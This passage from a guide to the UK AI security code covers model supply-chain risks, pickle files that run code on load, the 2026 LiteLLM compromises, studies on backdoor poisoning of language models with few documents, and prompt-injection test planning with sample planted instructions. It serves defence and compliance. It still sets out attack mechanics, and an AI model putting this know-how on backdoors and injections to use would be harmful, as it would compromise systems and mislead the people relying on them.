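Both models in the council's inventory belong to another company, and the fraud company builds on a model trained by people it does not know. Provision 2.4 requires Developers and System Operators to assess the AI-specific risks of any external component as part of their existing checks on outside software. More generally, Provision 7.1 requires secure supply chain processes.

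### Admitting an outside model

The UK government's implementation guide recommends using only approved sources and keeping approved models in an internal repository. The fraud company could turn this into a procedure for any model from a public hub, a website where anyone can publish models:

1. Find out who published the model. Look for a link to the hub account on the producer's own website, because an impostor can open an account with a similar name.
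2. Read the licence and confirm that it allows commercial use and retraining.
3. Read the model card, which should describe the training data, intended use, test results and limitations.
4. Check the file format and scan the file for code before anyone loads it.
5. Assess what harm the model could do if its producer were hostile or careless.
6. Save the exact version in the internal repository, and stop production servers from downloading models from anywhere else.
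7. Set up alerts for changes and security notices, and name someone to read them.

The easiest way to defeat this procedure is to try out a model on a laptop before step 4, because any malicious code in the file will already have run by the time that step begins.

The council can't scan or store a model it rents, so it has to rely on the provider's documentation, published benchmarks and its own tests. If it ever runs its own embedding model, the full procedure applies to that model.

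### How a model file can run code

To save a trained model, a program serialises it, which means turning the objects in memory into a file. Many Python programs use a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can make Python find a function by name and call it with values from the file. Normally these functions create lists of numbers, but an attacker can write a file that calls the function for running operating system commands.

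The commands run while the file loads, before anyone asks the model for a prediction. They have the permissions of the program that opened the file, which on the fraud company's training server could include access to real payments. The model may then work normally, so nobody has a reason to look for a problem.

A scanner reads the instructions without running them and flags dangerous functions, but it can miss any that aren't on its list. Python runs the instructions in order, so a deliberately damaged file can cause harm before the load fails, while a scanner may stop scanning the same file because it can't read it. Allowing only a short list of harmless functions is safer. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has done this by default since version 2.6 in early 2025, although a flaw in earlier versions let files bypass the same restriction.

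Other formats contain no instructions. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The XGBoost library can save boosted decision trees as JSON text. If a model comes only as a pickle, the company can load it once on a disposable machine with no network access or stored passwords, save it in a safer format and then delete the machine.

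These formats don't make the model itself trustworthy. A poisoned model is still poisoned when saved as safetensors, because the attack is in the weights. Some models also come with separate Python files, which a loading library will run if the user allows it. The program that reads the file may have bugs too, so it needs to be kept patched.

### Bills of materials for models

A software bill of materials lets a company search for a component in all its systems at once. In January 2025, the guide said that these lists covered libraries and system components but not models or datasets, and that lists for AI were still emerging. This was already a little out of date, because OWASP's CycloneDX format could describe models from 2023 and the Linux Foundation's SPDX format added sections for AI and datasets in 2024, although there was no agreed minimum for what to record.

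The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (2026) now provides one, with 50 elements in seven groups. The NCSC is one of its publishers, so UK organisations have good reason to use it for provision 7.1. The table applies the document's 13 model elements to an imaginary fraud-detection model that comes from a hub and has almost no published information from its producer.

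| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Card Screen Base |
| Identifier | Hub address and the code of the exact revision |
| Version | Unknown |
| Timestamp | 14 March 2026, the last change to the file |
| Producer | A hub account; real identity unknown |
| Description | Scores card payments; limitations and parent model unknown |
| Hash value and hash algorithm (two elements) | A SHA-256 fingerprint that the company calculated from the file |
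| Properties | 900 boosted decision trees |
| Input and output | 42 facts about a payment in, a score from 0 to 1 out |
| Training | Unknown |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, according to the hub |
| External references | None |

Nearly all of the ten dataset elements, which include provenance and sensitivity, would be marked "unknown". That is still better than leaving them blank, because it shows that somebody looked for the information.

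The accuracy of a bill of materials depends on its author, and a signature on it proves only who wrote it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also warns that the list will do little to improve security unless organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes the US cyber security agency CISA saying in 2023 that software lists should include AI models and the data they depend on. CISA updated the general list for software in July 2026 with its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), notes that this list applies to all software but that AI may need additional elements. The G7 list is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), expects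 it to help companies with some duties under the EU's AI Act. Buyers can therefore ask for a specific, recognised list, but the code does not require suppliers to provide one.

### A fraud model with no documentation

Under provision 7.2, System Operators that use a model or component that isn't well documented or secured must be able to justify the decision in writing. Developers and System Operators must also assess the risks of the model or component and put mitigating controls in place (7.2.1), and System Operators must share the documentation with End-users (7.2.2).

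In the guide's example, a company wants to use a fraud-detection model from a public hub. The model produces fewer false positives (honest payments wrongly flagged as fraud) than any other, which will help the company win customers. But it has no model card or other documentation, and its developer can't provide more details.

It should first check whether the model is really better. A detector that never flags anything has no false positives, so the company has to compare models at the same rate of catching fraud. It should also use its own recent payments, because nobody knows whether the model's training data included the public test sets. With invented figures, the justification might read:

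| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Need | The current detector flags 5,000 honest payments a month, and clients complain |
| Comparison | With every model set to catch 80% of fraud, this one flags 3,000 honest payments and the best documented one 4,200 |
| Unknown | Training data, real identity of the producer, known weaknesses |
| Enquiries | Two messages to the producer, who had no further details |
| Worst plausible harm | The model passes payments with a secret feature that a gang knows about |
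| Controls | File scan, conversion to JSON, tests against evasion, spending caps outside the model, old detector on standby |
| Decision | Head of risk approves for six months |

The real benefit is 1,200 fewer false alarms than the documented alternative, rather than 2,000 fewer than the current detector, and someone has to decide whether that benefit is worth the unknowns.

The guide suggests attack tests, closer monitoring, legal checks, a gradual rollout on low-risk cases, and hiring former members of the model's development team to help with testing. Their help would be valuable, but a company that can find them should first ask them for the missing documentation.

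A rollout might have three stages. For the first month, the new model scores a copy of each payment while the old model makes the decisions. The new model then decides on payments under £50 for two clients who have agreed to take part. In the third stage, it decides on all payments for all clients. The company would go back to the old model if the new one caught clearly less fraud.

These stages need a lot of data. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 100,000 payments contain about 100 frauds, and a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reducing that margin to two points takes about 1.5 million payments. Even then, a gang that knows the secret feature can wait until the model handles large payments. The small stages limit early losses, but the company needs the spending caps permanently.

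Under the guide, users in the rollout would receive an accessible document explaining the choice, the reasons for it and the mitigations. For the clients' fraud staff, it could begin: "From 1 March, a new model will decide whether to approve payments under £50. We don't know what data its producer trained it on. We chose it because it raised fewer false alarms in our tests. Spending caps still apply, and we can return to the old model within an hour. Please report any suspicious payment that it approves."

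Provision 7.2.2 covers all End-users, so the other clients' staff need the notice before the model reaches them. Read literally, the provision also requires the company to share the risk assessment. As with warnings about unresolved threats, the company should leave out details that would help a thief, such as its evasion test results.

### Whether the duty to justify restrains anyone

The duty is weak as written. DSIT gives the lack of another supplier as one example of a justification, but allows others. The guide accepts a commercial advantage as a justification even though other models are available. In all four of its examples, the organisation uses the component.

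The code doesn't define "well-documented" either. Large commercial providers rarely say exactly what they trained their models on, so 7.2 could apply to most chatbots or to almost nothing, depending on how strictly one reads the term. An organisation should set its own minimum, such as a known producer, a licence, test results and a description of the training data, before it considers a particular model.

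The notice to End-users probably restrains companies more than the justification does. A product manager can easily write a justification for an internal file, but it is harder to tell a bank's fraud team that nobody knows how the model was trained, because the bank may object or leave. An organisation can strengthen the justification by requiring a signature from someone who doesn't benefit from the launch and by setting an expiry date. It should also decide in advance what would make it refuse, such as a missing licence, which no justification can make up for.

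### The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives an organisation a single interface to many companies' models, so it often stores the access keys for all of them. Attackers put malicious code into its releases twice in 2026.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's release pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking it, and so installed a malicious one. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public store for Python packages, traces the attack to an access token that the malicious version exposed. On 24 March, the attackers used PyPI to publish two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys.

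LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. The malicious versions reached people who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, including some who got it indirectly through another package. The official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe because it specified the version of every package it used.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials and signed images. These changes would probably have reassured a customer who reviewed the company that summer.

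In May, LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool. The company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), describes how this led to the theft of three tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). LiteLLM (2026) admitted that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the packages on 21 October.

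The release was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, according to the times in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). The malware started whenever any Python program ran on the machine, not just LiteLLM. Martin cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

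For LiteLLM, following provision 6.1 on access control would have meant revoking the exposed key, and following 7.1 on secure supply chain processes would have meant pinning Trivy to a specific version. For LiteLLM's users, 7.1 was the most useful provision. Those who stayed on an older version or waited three days before installing new releases avoided the October attack. Checking the signature wouldn't have helped, because it was genuine. Choosing the container label "main-stable" wouldn't have helped either, because Cornelißen lists it among the labels that pointed to infected images. A label can move to a new image, so users have to specify the image's fingerprint.

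Due diligence under 2.4 would probably have helped little, since a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal a forgotten key. A bill of materials would have listed the malicious version as an ordinary component, but after the announcement it could have shown within minutes which systems contained that version. Limited permissions and a spending cap on each key would have reduced the damage from the theft.

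### Patching deadlines

The guide recommends scanning third-party components regularly, for example daily. Its chatbot example allows 48 hours to patch critical vulnerabilities, 14 days for moderate ones and 30 days for low-risk ones. It sets no deadline for "high" severity, which common scales place between moderate and critical, and the guide doesn't say when the deadlines start. An organisation could allow seven days for high-severity flaws and count from the date the fix is published, so that a late scan doesn't extend the deadline.

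Waiting before installing a new release delays security fixes. The council could wait three days before installing ordinary updates but skip the wait for critical fixes. Someone would still read the security notice for each critical fix, install it on an isolated machine and look for unexpected network connections before rolling it out.

Forty-eight hours may still be too long for a system exposed to the internet. LiteLLM warns that attackers can use AI agents to work out immediately from a public patch how to exploit the flaw. The company plans to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. Customers who get the early fix will be safer, but everyone else will get it at the same time as attackers.

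Patches fix the software around a model, such as the program that loads it. Fixing a weakness in the model's weights usually requires retraining or replacing the model. There may be nobody to do that for the undocumented fraud model, which is another reason for the company to keep its old detector.

### Cloud contracts and what a small buyer can get

Provision 2.7 requires due diligence on external providers but only recommends ensuring that they follow the code. Provision 3.3 recommends that System Operators obtain assurance that any outside company responsible for an AI security risk can deal with it. Provision 6.6 recommends cloud contracts that support compliance with "the above requirements", which presumably means at least the rest of Principle 6.

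The guide suggests contract terms on access control, data protection, incident response and audits. In its example, a chatbot's developers ask their model provider to commit to encryption, isolated data, set retention periods, limited logging and no training on customer data. The provider refuses to put these commitments in the contract, so the developers switch to a provider that will.

The example is realistic about how a small customer can exert pressure. The council probably can't negotiate special terms with a large model provider, but it can compare the standard terms of several and choose. It might expect something like this:

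| What the council wants | What it can probably get | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| No training on applicants' data | A clause in the standard business terms | Choose another provider |
| Short retention | A setting, or a more expensive plan | Remove more personal data before sending |
| A right to audit | An independent auditor's report | Check which services and dates the report covers |
| Details of the training data | A general summary | Assume it could be poisoned and limit the chatbot's permissions |
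| Warning of breaches and withdrawn models | Standard notice periods and a public schedule | Keep a second provider ready |

Councils can also buy together, since a provider has more reason to answer fifty councils than one. The guide advises the small open-access team to send suppliers a simple self-assessment checklist. A large provider may ignore the checklist, but the team can fill it in from published documents and record which answers are missing.

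The guide also tells organisations to ask providers for evidence that they follow the code. A provider abroad may never have heard of a voluntary UK code, and a bare statement of compliance is weak evidence. The council will learn more by asking about particular provisions, such as how the provider protects its API (6.2) and whether it tests its incident plan (6.5).

### Evidence for the supply chain

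An assessor could name a package, such as the October version of LiteLLM, and time how long the organisation takes to list every system that has ever contained it. The list should include systems where the package was installed as a dependency of another package.

| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | A dated assessment for each outside model, with scan results from before anyone first loaded it | Staff can download models straight to production |
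| 2.7 | Provider reviews that cite specific documents and list unanswered questions | A supplier's statement of compliance and nothing else |
| 3.3 | A list of the risks each provider handles, with the assurance received for each | Both sides think the other is responsible |
| 6.6 | Contract terms matched to the provisions they support | Nobody has read the terms since signing |
| 7.1 | Fixed component versions, current bills of materials, and patch records with dates | Builds that always install the latest version |
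| 7.2 | A justification that compares documented alternatives, with a signature and an expiry date | A justification written after launch |
| 7.2.1 | A risk assessment for the component, rollout results and a tested way back to the old one | The same controls as for a documented model |
| 7.2.2 | The notice, and proof that it reached users before the component did | A notice that leaves out what the organisation doesn't know |

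## Recording training data, model versions and prompts

When the fraud company considered the undocumented model from a public hub, it had to write "unknown" beside the training data. This is normal for public models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covered 1.9 million models on the hub Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% declared their training datasets. Principle 8 addresses the problem by having Developers record such details while they still know them.

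Provision 2.3 requires Developers to keep an audit trail of the system's operation and the life cycle of its models, datasets and prompts, to support data preparation, security audits and incident response. Provision 8.1 extends this to the system's design and the plans for maintaining it after release. DSIT recommends, but does not require, that Developers give these documents to System Operators and Data Custodians. It also recommends that the documents include the sources of training data, including human feedback, and the system's scope, limitations, guardrails, retention times, review frequency and likely failures (8.1.1).

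The UK government's implementation guide suggests architecture decision records, which are short notes on a design choice and the reasons for it. The fraud company might write, "We chose boosted trees because investigators have to explain decisions. A deep network caught 1% more fraud in our tests." Anyone who later wants to switch can see what the company would gain and lose. For a model the company trained, the guide also suggests a model card. The council's developers would document their prompts, the policies in the retrieval store and the failures they expect.

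### Why the code plans for late discovery

Research published since the code came out supports DSIT's warning that Developers will find poisoned data late, if at all, because an attack may need very few documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text and trained each combination three times. Each poisoned document started with an extract from an ordinary one, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, which here meant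 writing gibberish after the phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, whereas earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250.

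Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, though, and the study didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. Its poisoned documents stated, in ordinary prose, that a file path containing "anthropic" calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. After later training on clean data, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. But the attack used roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the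 figure was 20% with the same share of poisoned text and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that 250 documents isn't enough for every attack.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) reported a less alarming result in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models to favour one brand over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose shifted preferences by 19 percentage points, but fine-tuning on clean data reduced the shift to 2.6 points. They also estimated from simulations that an attempt to plant text in a training set through a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of success. Planting 250 documents would therefore take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which would be a lot to do by hand but is feasible with a bot.

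Developers can't rely on filters to remove poisoned data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected output from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers. About two thirds of the code samples they checked had defects, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. For fine-tuning data, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that even the most promising filter missed most of the poisoned examples.

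### Is a URL and a time enough?

Provision 8.2 requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Provision 8.2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as a URL, and the date and time of collection, so that Developers can tell whether a reported attack reached their data. Neither provision would help with the gang's undisputed payments, which arrive in private records, so the fraud company has to rely on its general audit trail under provision 2.3.

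The page behind a URL can change. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, using image datasets published as lists of URLs. People who use such a dataset download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put up different images. The researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets, each with hundreds of millions of images, for $60.

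They recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. The idea was adopted for six datasets, but checking hashes can also reject harmless changes, such as a site resizing a picture. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, 1.8 million no longer matched their hashes, so a downloader that rejected every mismatch would have lost 62% of the images.

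A Developer has to discard data only when it compares its download with someone else's earlier copy, not when it just hashes what it downloads and records the hash.

### Searching for a poisoned page

Suppose the small open-access team trained its contract model on public web pages. In June, the owner of a legal blog reports that an intruder altered a page about termination clauses. The owner's backup from 1 March is clean and the one from 8 March is poisoned. The team's records show that it collected the page on 3 March at 02:14.

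If the team recorded only the URL and time, it knows that it has the page but not which version. It must either assume that it has a harmful version, and perhaps retrain the model, or keep using the model without knowing.

If the team also recorded a hash, it can ask the owner for both backups, run each through the text extractor it used in March, and compare the hashes of the results with its record. The poisoned version matches, so the team searches all its records for that hash and finds the same text at three other addresses. The team should hash the extracted text as well as the raw page, because adverts and dates can change the raw page on every visit.

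| Question | URL and time | URL, time and hash |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team collect the page? | Yes | Yes |
| Which version? | Unknown | The poisoned one |
| Is the same text elsewhere in the data? | Unknown | Yes, at three other addresses |
| Is a reworded copy in the data? | Unknown | Unknown |

A hash can't replace the URL and time. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, so the text someone reports won't have the same hash as the text a crawler stored. Zhang and colleagues had to use crawl records to show that its output had reached Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training sets draw on. They also found that the public training set FineWeb contained a page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in endless generated text. The page's collection time in FineWeb matched Common Crawl's record to the second, which confirmed that both came from the same visit.

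Developers should therefore record all three. The minimum in 8.2.1 is too low, and raising it would take little storage. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for a billion pages would fit in 32 gigabytes. Keeping the text itself would be better, because the team could search it for a suspicious phrase, but the text takes far more space and keeping it may conflict with duties to delete data.

The team also has to know which datasets kept the page after filtering and which model versions were trained on them. Even then, a match shows only that the model was trained on the page. Four copies probably wouldn't create a backdoor, so the team should look for other pages the same intruder planted and try the suspected trigger on the model.

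### What a hash proves about a model file

Provision 8.1.2 requires Developers to release hashes for any model components they share, so that recipients can "verify the authenticity" of those components. A hash alone proves only that a file is identical to the one originally hashed. It doesn't identify who calculated the hash or show whether the model had already been poisoned.

A hash also gives little protection if it is stored beside the model file, because an intruder with the open-access team's hub password could upload a different model and replace the hash too. The guide recommends publishing hashes on the hub, the team's website and its code repository. This helps if the three have separate logins and users check more than one. The fraud company would send hashes to clients that receive its models, and the commercial provider would give them to a cloud company that hosts its model.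 The council has no model files to share, so the guide marks the measure as not applicable to its chatbot.

Users may not check the hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked at two older datasets that came with hashes and found that nearly all the third-party download programs ignored them. The program that loads a model should therefore compare the hashes itself and stop if they don't match.

### Signing models

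A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The producer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Sigstore, the framework described in *Sentry* (2025), can add a certificate and an entry in a public log. Users must still know whose signature to expect, because an intruder can sign a file under another name.

| Protection | Intruder has the hub password | Intruder controls the release pipeline |
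|---|---|---|
| Hash beside the file | Replaces both | Publishes a matching hash |
| Hash on a separate site | Fails if users check that site | Publishes a matching hash |
| Signature | Fails if users check who signed | Gets a genuine signature on a bad file |

The last cell describes the second LiteLLM attack, in which the company's own pipeline signed the malicious packages. To reduce the risk that an insider alters a model before publication, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing the model as soon as training ends. Users should verify the signature just before loading the model.

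CoSAI also recommends signing a single list of the hashes of all the model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that signing only the weights does not prevent, because it works through the templates and settings around the model and leaves the weights intact. Signing the whole release prevents the attack but, according to the paper, is rare on open hubs.

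Adoption is further along at a few large companies. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for model signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in June 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. That would suit the small team, which might never sign its models by hand. The signature would prove which model reached the hub, but not that it matches the one that came out of training.

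Researchers sometimes find weaknesses in hash and signature algorithms. Developers should therefore record which algorithm each hash and signature uses, so that they know which files to sign again.

### The prompt log

Provision 8.3 recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how a system works. Provision 2.3 requires an audit trail for prompts, and a Developer probably could not meet that requirement without such a log.

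The guide would record the date, the user's ID and a description of each change, and alert administrators when someone edits a prompt that contains guardrails. A description isn't enough, because "minor wording fix" could hide the removal of a safeguard. The log should keep the exact text. An entry for the council's planning chatbot might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 15, replacing 14 |
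| Live from | 12 November 2026, 10:42 |
| Changed by | Lead developer |
| Approved by | Security lead |
| Exact change | Added "Keep each summary under 200 words." |
| Reason | Officers found the summaries too long |
| Model | Same dated version as before |
| Tests | 40 dummy applications with hidden instructions; results unchanged |
| Way back | Version 14, already tested with this model |

Two weeks later, officers notice that summaries of long applications no longer cite page numbers, which they need to check claims. The log points to version 15, and a quick test confirms that the model drops page numbers to stay under the limit. Without the log, the council might have spent days blaming the provider's model.

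Unauthorised changes can do more damage. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI evidently had some record of the change, since it knew the time, but the record didn't stop the change from reaching the public. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor its answers around the clock.

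A log is more likely to catch such a change if software compares it with the live system. Every few minutes, a program could hash the prompt the chatbot is using and alert the security lead if the hash doesn't match the latest approved entry. The people who edit prompts shouldn't be able to edit the log or switch off the alert.

DSIT allows Developers to show the log to System Operators and End-users, and the guide recommends giving System Operators and Data Custodians access. The council could let officers read a plain summary of each change. It might withhold the exact wording of its defences against hidden instructions, though it shouldn't rely on that wording staying secret.

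### Evidence for records

An assessor could give the Developer a web address and a passage of text, then time how long the Developer takes to say whether any model was trained on them. To check the prompt records, the assessor could pick a past date and ask for the exact prompt text in use at noon that day.

| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | A trail from a live model back to its data, code and prompt | Separate records that nobody can link |
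| 8.1 | Dated design decisions with reasons, and a maintenance plan that staff follow | Documents all written in the week before the audit |
| 8.1.1 | A model card that names known failures and data sources | A card that lists only strengths |
| 8.1.2 | Hashes for every file in the release, held apart from the files, and a loader that rejects a mismatch | A hash for the weights alone, on the same page |
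| 8.2 | A record of how each public dataset was obtained, filtered and used | "Public web data" as the whole entry |
| 8.2.1 | URL, time and content hash for each page, with results of a practice search | URLs with no times |
| 8.3 | Exact old and new prompts, with approvals, and an alert from a test change | A live prompt that doesn't match the latest entry |

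## Testing before release and before deployment

The council can find out from its records which prompt its planning chatbot is using, but not whether the chatbot resists a malicious PDF. Principle 9 requires Developers to test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment before releasing it (9.1), and System Operators to test the system before deploying it, with support from Developers (9.2). DSIT introduces Principle 10 by saying that organisations should "consider" pre-deployment testing, but provision 9.2 should take priority because it is a numbered requirement.

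### Why one test isn't enough

A model's developer can't know what each customer will connect it to, and the same model can be safe in one system and easy to attack in another. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports attack success rates against undefended agents of 58% in a messaging application, 19% in banking and 0% in office work.

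A product may also use more than one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which has since been replaced, describes classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. In one coding test, 9.26% of attacks succeeded overall, but none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A customer who looked only at the newer model's result would have badly underestimated the product's risk.

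The council built its chatbot on a rented model and also operates it, so it has to run both the pre-release and pre-deployment tests itself. The pre-release test can use a development copy, but the pre-deployment test should use the live prompt, policies, user accounts and browser settings, because a mistake in any of these could undo a control that worked in development. The UK government's implementation guide suggests automated pre-deployment tests that cover accuracy, performance under heavy use and common attacks.

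DSIT recommends that Developers share their test findings with System Operators (9.3). In the UK government's example, the fraud detector's developers report that it stops fewer evasion attacks when payments go to shops the cardholder already uses. An operator who knows this can test those payments more heavily. It is odd that 9.3 is only a recommendation, since operators can hardly test "with support from Developers" if the developers don't share their results.

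### Re-running evaluations on someone else's model

Provision 7.3 requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. Under the more lenient guide, a chatbot's developers can either consult the provider's evaluations or run their own. Reading the provider's evaluations doesn't count as re-running them, and the provider won't have tested its model on planning applications. The council should use the provider's results to decide what to test, then run its own dummy applications through the API.

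The guide's fraud example shows why the tests should be reusable. A change in money-laundering law widens the definition of a suspicious transaction to include smaller amounts. The detector hasn't changed, but it is now wrong to pass some payments that it correctly passed last month. The company has to relabel its test payments before it reruns the tests, or the detector will get the same good score as it did under the old law.

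### A test plan for the PDF summariser

The guide recommends basing the tests on the threat model, and its chatbot example concentrates on indirect injection through uploaded PDFs. The council's plan might look like this:

| Test | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Summarise 100 past applications, with 50 officers working at once | At most 3 summaries get a decisive fact wrong; each takes under a minute |
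| Ordinary security | Try to log in as another user, upload damaged files and break out of the text extractor | No serious flaw remains open; the extractor can't reach the network |
| Injected documents | Upload 300 dummy applications, each with a different planted instruction | At most 8 false summaries |
| Data leakage | Put an invented phrase in one application, then summarise others | The phrase never appears, and the browser contacts no outside address |
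| Tool misuse | Replace the model with a tester who requests emails and record changes | The software refuses every request |
| Exhausted budget | Send huge and repeated uploads | The limits work and spending stops at the cap |

The summariser isn't supposed to have any tools, but the tool test is still worth running because somebody may have connected one during development.

A single leak or misused tool means the code is faulty and the launch should wait. False summaries can't be ruled out, so the council should set a limit on them before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a team that gets 14 false summaries the week before launch will be tempted to set the limit at 15.

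Each planted instruction should tell the chatbot to make a specific false claim, such as "no objections received" for an application with three objections. Software can then search the output for that claim, and a person can read the unclear cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses fixed checks of this kind to decide whether an attack has worked. It also measures whether the agent still completes the user's task while under attack. The council needs to measure this too, because a chatbot that refused to summarise anything would pass the injection test.

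### What 300 attempts can show

Suppose that none of the 300 planted instructions works. If each had the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts in the test. At a 1% success rate, a service that faced 10,000 attempts a year could suffer about 100 successful attacks a year, even if none succeeded in testing. The council would face far fewer attempts. If it received 3,000 applications a year and 1% of them contained an attack, the same success rate would mean one false summary about every three years.

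| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Possible successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 720 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The first row shows the council's existing test suite of 40 dummy applications with hidden instructions. Forty applications are enough to catch a serious fault after a prompt change, but too few to justify a launch.

The limit of eight false summaries in 300 attempts, or 2.7%, comes from the same reasoning. Suppose the council wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of planted instructions work. A chatbot with a true rate of 5% would produce eight or fewer false summaries only 3.4% of the time. A limit of nine would be too high, because the same chatbot would pass 6.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

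These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but repeated attacks on the same scenario aren't. In the Opus 4.6 figures, 78.6% of attacks on the graphical interface had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have reached 79%. Evidently some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. The council should therefore write 300 different documents rather than upload 30 documents ten times each.

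The same problem affects published results. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on, across 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. Treating these as 1,100 independent attempts gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the attack success rate. If the ten attempts at each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 2.7%.

### Attackers who adapt

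A bigger problem is that the 1% success rate applies only to the documents in the test, while a real attacker can keep trying until one works. Suppose a developer's agent rents the same model, guesses roughly what the council's prompt says and tests documents privately. At a success rate of 1%, the agent needs about 100 tries on average to find one that works, and then uploads only that document. The council sees a single attempt, whose chance of success may be far above 1%.

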